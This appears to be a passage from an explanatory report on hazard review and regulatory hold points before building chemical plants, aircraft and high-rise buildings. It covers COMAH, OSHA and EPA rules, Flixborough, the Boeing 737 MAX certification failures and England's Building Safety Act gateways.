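EU law requires the larger sites to show the results of this kind of work to a public authority. Under Article 10 of the Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the operator of an upper-tier site must submit a safety report that identifies the major-accident hazards and shows that the equipment linked to them is designed and built to be adequately safe and reliable. The report must also give the authority enough information to decide what may be built nearby. Article 10 doesn't prescribe HAZOP or any other method.

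The authority must examine the report and send its conclusions to the operator before "construction or operation" starts. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, Article 10 allows the authority to prohibit the operator from bringing the site into use, but not from building it.

Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) put the directive into national law and adopted the stricter reading of that "or". Regulation 9, *Requirements relating to the preparation of safety reports*, requires the operator of a new upper-tier site to send the authority a report a reasonable time before construction. The operator may not start building until it has received the authority's conclusions. It must then report and wait again before starting operation, though it needn't resend information that is still valid. The same applies before any modification that changes the inventory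 of dangerous substances.

Building therefore has to wait in Britain, but this requirement is weaker than an American construction permit because Regulation 9 requires the operator only to have received the conclusions, even if they are unfavourable. The main sanction comes later. According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a guide from the British safety regulator, the authority must prohibit operation if there is evidence that the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. A company that received such a verdict on its drawings could perhaps start building anyway, but few boards would approve spending money on a plant that the authority would have to keep shut.

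Ireland has its own COMAH regulations under the same directive. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) tells inspectors to consider whether a report is so deficient that they should reject it and require a new one.

British planning law separately requires a company to get hazardous substances consent before it keeps large quantities of a listed substance on a site. The planning authority asks the safety regulator for advice before deciding. The check mainly concerns location, so it can keep a chlorine store away from a school, but it doesn't examine the pipework in detail.

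### The American rules

In the United States, the main federal rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard (OSHA, 1992), which is meant to protect employees from catastrophic releases of toxic, flammable and explosive chemicals. The standard applies to processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions.

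The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employer to compile written information about the process before beginning the hazard analysis. This information must include the chemistry, the largest intended inventory, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, the piping diagrams and the design basis for the relief system. OSHA notes in its guidance that both the hazard-analysis team and the people who review the plant before start-up will need it.

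The employer may choose a HAZOP or one of several other methods, including fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis must cover previous incidents that could have been catastrophic, the location of buildings, and human factors. At least one member of the team must have experience of the specific process, and another must know the method. The employer must record what it will do about each recommendation and write a schedule, but the rule doesn't require it to say who is responsible for each action. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

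Before the employer brings hazardous chemicals into a new plant, it must carry out a pre-startup safety review. The review confirms that the plant was built as designed, that the operators are trained, and that the hazard analysis has been done and its recommendations dealt with. The employer does all of this itself, and the standard doesn't require it to send the analysis to OSHA for approval or to ask permission before it builds.

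Under this standard, a company could hold its first HAZOP a month after finishing a plant and still comply, as long as it resolved the recommendations before start-up. Most companies have good financial reasons to do the study earlier, but a company in a hurry has an incentive to delay it.

The federal Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme requires companies to get a permit before they build a large new chemical plant, but the permit covers the pollution the plant will emit in normal use. The permitting agency doesn't search the design for ways the plant could explode. According to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in May 2026 to let companies put up building shells and lay certain foundations before they have the permit. The NRC made a similar proposal for reactors two months later.

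The Clean Air Act also has a general duty clause that requires owners to identify the hazards of accidental releases and to design and maintain a safe facility. The clause comes close to requiring a design review, but it has no hold point. In September 2026 EPA adopted a rule that a plant's federal operating permit doesn't have to include the clause as a requirement, though it must still include the agency's more detailed accident rules.

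New Jersey goes further than the federal government. It passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The state's environment department reviews companies' programmes for preventing accidents, and since 2008 it has required covered sites to study whether they could use safer technology. The rules also appear to involve the department before a company builds a new process, which would put New Jersey closer to British practice than to OSHA's.

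#### EPA's changing rule on safer technology

EPA's accident rules, the Risk Management Program, protect people outside a plant as well as its workers. The program's strictest level, Program 3, follows OSHA's standard and includes the same kind of hazard analysis, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains. In 2017 the Obama administration added a requirement that companies also look for safer ways to make their products. The first Trump administration withdrew it in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2024.

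The 2024 version requires refineries and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes to carry out a safer technology and alternatives analysis, in which they consider, for instance, whether a plant could hold less of a toxic chemical or replace it with a milder one. Some must also implement at least one practicable measure. The companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq.

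In February 2026, EPA proposed to remove the duty before that date. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would revise much of the 2024 rule. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a guide from the law firm Spencer Fane, lists 14 substantive issues in the proposal. Existing plants would no longer have to look for safer technology, but companies in every industry would have to do the analysis for new Program 3 processes. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), EPA defends this change with its long-held view that such analyses work best during the design of a new process.

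EPA's focus on new processes is reasonable because a design costs least to change before the plant is built. But chemical plants run for decades, so a rule limited to new processes would leave most of today's hazards in place for a long time. The proposal would also drop the duty to act on the results of the review, so a company could identify and document a safer design but still build the original one.

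EPA expected to finish the rule in late 2026. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, dated 24 September, the campaign group Earthjustice, which opposes the changes, still described them as proposed. No final version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

### Flixborough

A review of a plant's original design can't catch hazards introduced by later changes. The best-known example is the explosion on 1 June 1974 at Flixborough, in eastern England, where the company Nypro made a raw material for nylon.

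In one part of the process, hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, flowed through six large reactors in a row. The liquid was under pressure and well above its normal boiling point, so any large leak would turn into a cloud of vapour. In late March 1974 the staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth directly to the sixth so that production could continue.

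The openings in the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Each reactor also stood a little lower than the one before it, so the fitters had to build the bypass with two bends. They joined each end to a reactor with a bellows, a flexible metal sleeve that allows for movement as equipment heats up.

Nypro's staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of this size would withstand the pressure. But this pipe was bent, so the pressure pushed on its two ends along different lines, which tended to twist the pipe and bend the bellows. Nobody calculated these forces. The only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Scaffolding supported the pipe. The staff tested the assembly, but at a pressure below that at which the plant's safety valves would open. The post of works engineer, normally held by a qualified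 mechanical engineer, had been vacant since earlier in the year.

The plant restarted with the bypass on 1 April. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, the bypass broke, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and formed a cloud that exploded. Twenty-eight people died, 18 of them in the control room. Many more would probably have died on a weekday, when the offices were full.

The official inquiry blamed the bypass, though some engineers have since suggested that a smaller pipe broke first. The main lesson holds either way, because Nypro had put a pipe that no one had designed into the most dangerous part of its plant. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant.

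### Change control in chemical plants

Companies now do this through change control, which the chemical industry calls management of change. OSHA's standard is a good example of the procedure. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the existing design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. For any other change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address five matters before it makes the change:

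- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed in the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The Flixborough bypass would have been hard to approve under this list. It replaced a reactor with a pipe, so it wasn't a replacement in kind. If the company had been required to give a technical basis for the change, somebody should have asked for the missing calculation. The company would also have had to state how long the pipe would stay in place, which is useful because temporary repairs often become permanent.

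After approving a change, the employer must tell the affected workers about it and train them before restarting that part of the process. If the change alters the written process information, the employer must update the documents and carry out another pre-startup review. Companies usually run a small HAZOP on larger changes as well.

The authority seldom sees these changes in advance. COMAH requires an operator to wait for official conclusions only if a modification changes the inventory of dangerous substances, and most repairs don't. The company's own staff have to recognise that a job is a change, then find someone competent to judge it. Nypro would have struggled to find that person, because nobody on site was qualified to see what was wrong with the pipe. OSHA's list of changes doesn't mention staffing, so a company could lose its only mechanical engineer without having to follow the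 change procedure.

### What the method misses

A HAZOP depends on what the people in the room know. The guide words can prompt them to ask what happens when the cooling water stops, but they have to know the answer themselves. In December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the cooling had probably failed. As the temperature rose, a second and much more violent reaction began between the sodium metal in the vessel and the solvent. The owners didn't know this reaction was possible, although they had made more than a hundred batches.

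The board found no evidence that T2 had ever held a HAZOP. In one, the team would very likely have identified the loss of cooling as a hazard, since the plant depended on a single water supply. But they would still have underestimated the consequence unless someone had first heated a small sample in a laboratory to see what happened. HAZOP is therefore a poor substitute for experiments when the chemistry is new. OSHA's requirements to consider past incidents and include someone who knows the process are also much less useful for hazards that have not appeared before.

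Reviewing a plant section by section also hides interactions between sections. Suppose that ten vessels each have a relief valve, and that all ten valves discharge into one pipe leading to a flare, where the gas burns safely. The team examines each vessel and correctly finds that the pipe can carry the gas from that vessel alone. But if a power cut stops every cooling pump on the site, all ten valves open at once, and the pipe is far too small for the combined flow. Experienced leaders therefore add a final session on the whole plant to consider events such as a power cut, a loss of compressed air or a flood.

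A flood can also disable several layers of protection that seem independent. The Arkema plant at Crosby, Texas, stored organic peroxides, which break down and catch fire if they get too warm. It had refrigerated warehouses, emergency generators and a backup cooling system that used liquid nitrogen. In August 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey disabled all of them within a few days. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but some of the trailers flooded too, and their contents burned. An analyst who gave each of these systems a failure rate of 1 in 100 and multiplied the rates would have calculated an extremely small risk, because the calculation left out the chance that one flood could disable them all.

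## How aircraft designs are graded by the severity of their failures

A manufacturer does not need permission to build a prototype airliner. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides early which safety standards the design must meet and agrees with the manufacturer on how to prove that it meets them. The FAA withholds the type certificate until the proof is complete, and no airline can carry passengers in the aircraft before then.

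A late hold point suits aircraft better than it would suit reactors, because a half-built airliner endangers almost nobody outside its hangar and the first flights carry only a test crew. Before a prototype flies, its maker needs an experimental certificate, which limits where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board. But the money already spent creates just as much pressure to approve the design. By the time the FAA decides, the company has usually built several aircraft and sold many more.

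### From application to type certificate

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the steps for certifying an aircraft design. The application needs only a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and any preliminary data the company has. The aircraft must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. An airliner's manufacturer then has five years to complete certification before newer standards start to apply.

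Most standards for large aircraft are in Part 25. If a design has a novel feature that they don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Together, these requirements form the certification basis. The manufacturer writes a certification plan, which lists how it will show compliance with each requirement, for example by analysis, a ground test or a flight test. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft systems, advises manufacturers to get the agency's agreement on these methods early. At the end, the manufacturer must certify that it has met every requirement, and the FAA must find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

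A company that changes an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate. It must generally bring the parts affected by the change up to current standards, unless doing so would be impractical or add little safety.

### Starting from what the aircraft has to do

Engineers begin the safety work with a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, such as steering, braking and keeping the cabin pressurised, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. For example, pilots who know in flight that the wheel brakes have failed can choose a long runway, but if they find out only after touching down, the aircraft may run off the end. The brakes could also come on by themselves during take-off.

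None of these cases depends on whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric, so engineers can assess them before the brakes are designed. This lets them start earlier than a HAZOP team, although they must update the assessment as the design develops.

Engineers next do a preliminary system safety assessment, in which they check whether a proposed layout could meet the safety targets, often using fault trees. They turn the results into requirements for the parts, such as a rule that two hydraulic lines must run through different areas of the wing. In the final system safety assessment, they check the finished system against those requirements, using test results and failure rates for the actual equipment.

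Engineers also search for single events that could disable several systems at once, as the flood did at Crosby. They examine each zone of the aircraft to see which systems sit close together, and they study threats from outside those systems, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes the development process in ARP4754B and the assessment methods in ARP4761A, both published in December 2023. The FAA accepts these methods but doesn't require them.

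### The severity classes

The functional hazard assessment gives each failure a class based on its effects. The worse the effects, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots; some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
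| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

The regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309, states these limits only in words. A major failure must be "remote", for instance, and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable". The numbers come from the FAA's guidance, which also warns that a calculated probability of 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

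The class also determines how closely anyone examines the system. For a major failure, a manufacturer can often rely on the record of similar equipment in other aircraft. For most hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA expects a detailed safety analysis. An engineer who puts a failure in too low a class makes the target easier to meet and the mistake less likely to be noticed.

#### Where one in a billion came from

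British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them:

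1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

If 5,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 450 million hours, and a failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per flight hour would probably never occur. But if the design had 100 possible failures, each exactly at that limit, the fleet would suffer about 45 accidents, which few people would accept today. The FAA says that these numbers are not its goals for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The limit is best understood as a working rule to be used together with the ban on single failures, because it is much too weak without that ban.

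#### Why one sensor may not be enough

Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, which makes the flight controls push the nose down. If engineers class the result as major, one sensor just meets the target. If they class it as hazardous, the sensor fails 100 times more often than the target allows. If they class it as catastrophic, one sensor is unacceptable however reliable it is, because a single failure must never destroy the aircraft.

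Now suppose that the controls act only when two independent sensors agree. The chance that both go wrong in the same hour is

1 in 100,000 × 1 in 100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the catastrophic target.

That result assumes that both sensors were working at the start of the hour. An undetected failure, called a latent failure, can remain for many flights. If technicians check the second sensor only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken can reach 1 in 100. The combined frequency is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times above the target of 1 in a billion. To meet the target, they would have to check the sensor every 10 hours.

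### Software

Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate to use in failure-probability calculations. It also has too many possible states for engineers to test them all. Instead, they control how people write and check it, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophic failure, level B a hazardous one, level C a major one and level D a minor one. Level E is for software with no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Software must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

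These checks compare the program with its requirements. If a requirement is wrong, a program that follows it exactly will still do the wrong thing.

### The 2024 rule on system safety assessments

The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September that year, rewrote section 25.1309. The older wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, had only two classes of failure. Those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be extremely improbable, and any others that reduced the ability of the aircraft or crew to cope had to be improbable. The new text separates hazardous failures from major ones. It also adds to the regulation a ban on single failures that would be catastrophic. FAA guidance had already said since 1988 that the agency generally wouldn't accept a single failure as extremely improbable.

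The other main change concerns latent failures. The FAA conceded that its previous rules didn't stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden fault and one further failure could cause a disaster. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise keep them as short as possible. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things:

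- It would be impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults.
- Once one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is still remote.
- The combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000.

In the two-sensor example, the last condition alone would allow checks every 100 hours, but the technicians would still have to check every 10 hours to meet the overall target of 1 in a billion.

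Any inspection that the safety case depends on must now go into the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions. The FAA asked a working group for consistent criteria in 2006 and received its recommendations in 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did. The rule applies to companies seeking new certificates, so it does little about hidden faults in aircraft already flying.

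### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA granted an amended type certificate for the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, half a century after it certified the original 737. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is flight-control software. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

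#### The original grade

Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight turns that airline pilots almost never make. It activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. That class allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor and didn't require the detailed analysis that a higher class would have.

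The severity class depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, and FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The test should have led Boeing to reconsider the class, because ordinary airline pilots were unlikely to react faster than a test pilot who was expecting trouble.

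#### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Flight tests in early 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, when less air passes over the tail and the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. A single false angle-of-attack reading in ordinary flight soon after take-off could now trigger a movement four times as large as before.

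Boeing judged the enlarged version of MCAS to be no more dangerous than the original and kept it in the same severity class. It didn't properly assess what would happen if MCAS acted repeatedly. Five seconds after the pilots corrected the stabiliser, the software could move it again by up to 2.5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than twenty times.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted stabiliser movement only in isolation. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while the nose kept dropping. The FAA now warns in its guidance that failures classed individually as minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic in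 combination.

A review before construction would not have caught this flaw, because the stronger version of MCAS didn't exist until the prototypes were flying. Change control had a better chance of catching it, as at Flixborough, but the people responsible would have had to reopen the hazard assessment and check whether "major" was still the right severity rating.

#### What the FAA knew, and what it had delegated

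Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to the companies it regulates. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees check designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA couldn't hire enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft, and the engineers who understand a new system best often work for its maker. But the company that pays the employees checking its designs usually wants its certificate soon.

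According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's staff were responsible for nearly nine in ten of the MAX's certification plans by the end of the project. The FAA had also delegated to them the safety assessment that covered MCAS. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing hadn't sent them documents describing the change. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

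Pilots knew even less, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of their manuals. The officials who agreed believed that it worked only in extreme manoeuvres, and a jury later acquitted a Boeing pilot of deceiving them. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the House investigation concluded Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the House report partisan because the committee's Democratic staff had written it, but an international panel of regulators had already found in 2019 that Boeing gave the FAA only fragmented information about MCAS, to groups that had little contact with one another.

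After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency's risk analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA didn't ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash. It cleared a modified version in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

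#### A compliant aircraft

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

Indonesia's accident investigators explained that relying on a single sensor appeared to meet the requirements because Boeing had made mistaken assumptions about the pilots and hadn't fully considered the other alerts. The limits themselves were strict enough, since the long-standing policy on single failures would have ruled the design out if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. The 2024 rule would not have prevented the accidents by itself, because its ban on single failures doesn't apply to a failure that the manufacturer has classed as major.

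### The 2020 Act and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires makers of large aircraft to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them, and it penalizes companies that hide this information. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work.

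The FAA has since carried out several parts of the act. Section 115 requires it to make applicants document failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them, and it issued guidance on this in 2024. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if they act late or not at all. This addresses the central mistake with MCAS. But manufacturers may still assume that pilots will act correctly if the warning is recognisable and the work isn't excessive, and the FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of human error. The class of a failure can therefore still depend on someone's judgement of how pilots will respond under stress.

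The FAA's April 2024 final rule, *Safety Management Systems*, requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal, company-wide system for finding and controlling hazards. AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS* reports that the rule covers companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product. They have until 2027 to put the system in place.

Progress on disclosure has been slower. In January 2024, more than three years after the act, the FAA (2024) proposed detailed rules on certification plans. The rules would require manufacturers to update their plans with safety-critical information and keep disclosing it while an application is open. Such a rule would have required Boeing to report the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in the documents that certification engineers used.

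The act barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX still had the older system and weren't ready in time, so Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead. In 2024, Congress renewed several expiring parts of the act and, according to FAA testimony to the House committee, added yearly training for the company employees who do delegated work.

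The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In September 2025 it again let the company issue some of the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes and later production problems. Boeing and the FAA now issue them in alternate weeks. Boeing checks whether each aircraft matches the approved design, which carries less risk than letting it judge the design.

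Congress is considering a bipartisan bill to speed up type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The bill would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving its issue papers, the documents in which the agency and a manufacturer settle how to handle an unusual feature. Manufacturers have good reason to want quicker answers, since certifying these aircraft has taken years. But the international panel on the MAX thought that an issue paper on MCAS might have revealed its danger, so the FAA should be careful about which issue papers it drops.

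## Who answers by name for the design and its hazards

While Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, no federal rule required an aircraft manufacturer to name one executive who answered for its overall safety performance. The FAA had adopted such a rule for airlines in 2015, and its 2024 rule on safety management systems extended it to aircraft manufacturers.

Being accountable can mean signing a statement that a document is true, having the authority to stop work, facing legal penalties, or answering to an employer. A law can require any of these without the others.

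### Four meanings of accountability

An applicant for a reactor construction permit, or a duly authorised officer, must sign the application under oath or affirmation, according to eCFR's *Filing of application; oath or affirmation* (2026). NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* (2001) says this is mainly meant to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. But the signer doesn't need any power over the design, because the NRC accepts any representative whom senior management has authorised in writing to sign official documents.

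Two other rules support the oath. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires whatever a company submits to be complete and accurate in all material respects, so a company can break the rule without meaning to mislead anyone. eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (2026) forbids individuals, including contractors' employees, from submitting information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate.

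A person can also face a penalty without having signed anything. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act (U.S. Code, *Compliance with safety regulations*, 2022) covers the directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for nuclear facilities. If they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, they must notify the NRC immediately unless they know the NRC has already been told. Anyone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to do so faces a civil penalty. A director of a valve manufacturer could therefore be fined for knowingly failing to report such a defect in a valve, even without authority to stop work at the reactor.

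The FAA rule on accountable executives requires them to have the final say over the operations that their company's certificates allow, and to control the money and staff needed for those operations. They sign the company's safety policy but don't have to sign each safety assessment. The rule doesn't set a separate penalty for an executive whose company designs something unsafe.

The same rule relies on employers to hold everyone else to account. A company's safety policy must define the safety accountability of its managers and other employees, and state what behaviour can lead to discipline. An engineer who overlooks a hazard answers to the company, which may also be pressing to finish the design. To limit that pressure, companies must give employees a confidential way to report hazards. Companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for a product must also send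 the FAA a summary of these reports every six months.

#### The engineer's seal

An engineer's seal makes one person accountable for a design in several ways. American states license professional engineers, who stamp drawings to certify that they prepared the work or were in charge of it. An engineer can refuse to stamp a bad design, and the state can revoke the licence of an engineer who stamps carelessly. But most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, so many aircraft engineers don't need a licence.

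On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original drawings hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings, although no one had calculated whether the new connections would hold. The stamp later helped the state decide whom to punish. The firm's head and the project engineer lost their Missouri licences, and in 1988 a state court rejected their argument that the connections were the fabricator's responsibility.

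### Grenfell and the Building Safety Act

England introduced its newest hold point before construction after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. On 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor flat in the tower, a 24-storey block in west London. The flames reached the cladding that contractors had added in a refurbishment completed the year before, and spread up the outside of the building. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

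The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor had each treated the safety of the cladding as somebody else's responsibility. It also found that the local authority's building inspectors had failed to check the design properly, and that manufacturers had misled their customers about how their products behaved in a fire. Police said in 2024 that prosecutors were unlikely to decide on criminal charges before the end of 2026, more than nine years after the fire.

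Legal 500's *Higher Risk Buildings And Gateway 3* (2026) describes the three checks, called gateways, under the UK's Building Safety Act 2022. At Gateway 1, planning authorities consider fire safety. At Gateway 2, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before construction starts, and at Gateway 3 it checks the completed work. The construction rules cover hospitals, care homes and buildings with two or more homes, if they are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Before Gateway 2 took effect in October 2023, a builder could start work on a tower block while inspectors were still checking the plans.

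#### What the client must file

Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, nobody may start work on a new high-rise until the client, who commissions the building, has obtained the regulator's approval. The application must identify the client, the principal designer in charge of the design work, and the principal contractor running the construction. Each can be a company, but a company acting as principal designer or principal contractor must designate an individual to manage that role. If someone else applies on the client's behalf, the client must sign a statement that the information is correct.

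The main documents are:

- plans that show how the building would comply with the building regulations
- a statement of the design principles and building standards used
- a declaration about the competence of the people appointed
- a plan for controlling construction
- a plan for controlling changes to the design
- a plan for reporting serious safety problems during the work
- a fire and emergency file

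The regulator must consult the local fire authority unless it already has grounds to reject the application. It must approve the application unless the documents are inadequate or show that the work or the procedures would break the rules. If the applicant agrees, the regulator can also attach requirements to its approval, such as letting the builder lay the foundations but forbidding work above ground until it has approved a missing drawing. After approval, the builder needs the regulator's permission for major changes, must notify it of certain lesser ones, and must record the rest. People who break the building regulations can go to prison for up to two years.

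A large development can need several of these applications. BDC Magazine's *McLaren Secures Gateway 2 Approval for £229m Ebury Bridge Regeneration in Westminster* (2026) describes a phase of 334 homes in five buildings that needed four applications, each with its own design information.

#### Twelve weeks and the actual wait

The regulations give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building, or longer if the applicant agrees in writing. A House of Lords committee heard "consistent and repeated complaints" of decisions taking more than nine months, according to *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025). The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) lists 152 new-build applications in progress on 1 October 2025, covering 33,670 homes.

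The delays also prolonged existing dangers. An owner who wants to replace flammable cladding on an occupied tower needs Gateway 2 approval too, so residents may live behind the old cladding for months while the regulator checks the replacement design. A delay before building a new reactor, by contrast, exposes nobody to the plant's hazards.

The government began reforms in June 2025, including new leadership for the Building Safety Regulator. In August the regulator set up an Innovation Unit to handle new-build applications. By November, according to the regulator, it was approving 73% of all applications it decided, many with requirements. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026), a law firm's update, notes that the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive and became an independent body on 27 January 2026. In April it introduced a plan to speed up cladding repairs.

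The median approval time for new buildings fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August 2026 (Specification Online, *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments*, 2026). The table below combines figures for April to June (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) with figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026).

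| Type of work | Median time, April–June | Approval rate, April–June | Median time, to 1 November | Approval rate, to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rises and conversions | 22 weeks | 89% | 20 weeks | 95% |
| Cladding and other external repairs | 35 weeks | 85% | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Internal works | 28 weeks | 73% | 30 weeks | 91% |

The wait for new buildings has therefore more than halved since 2025, but it is still well over 12 weeks. The approval rates also leave out invalid and withdrawn applications, so they look better than most applicants' experience. Between April and June, 299 applications for internal works were invalid or withdrawn, and only 237 were decided. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones, so applicants are responsible for some of the delay.

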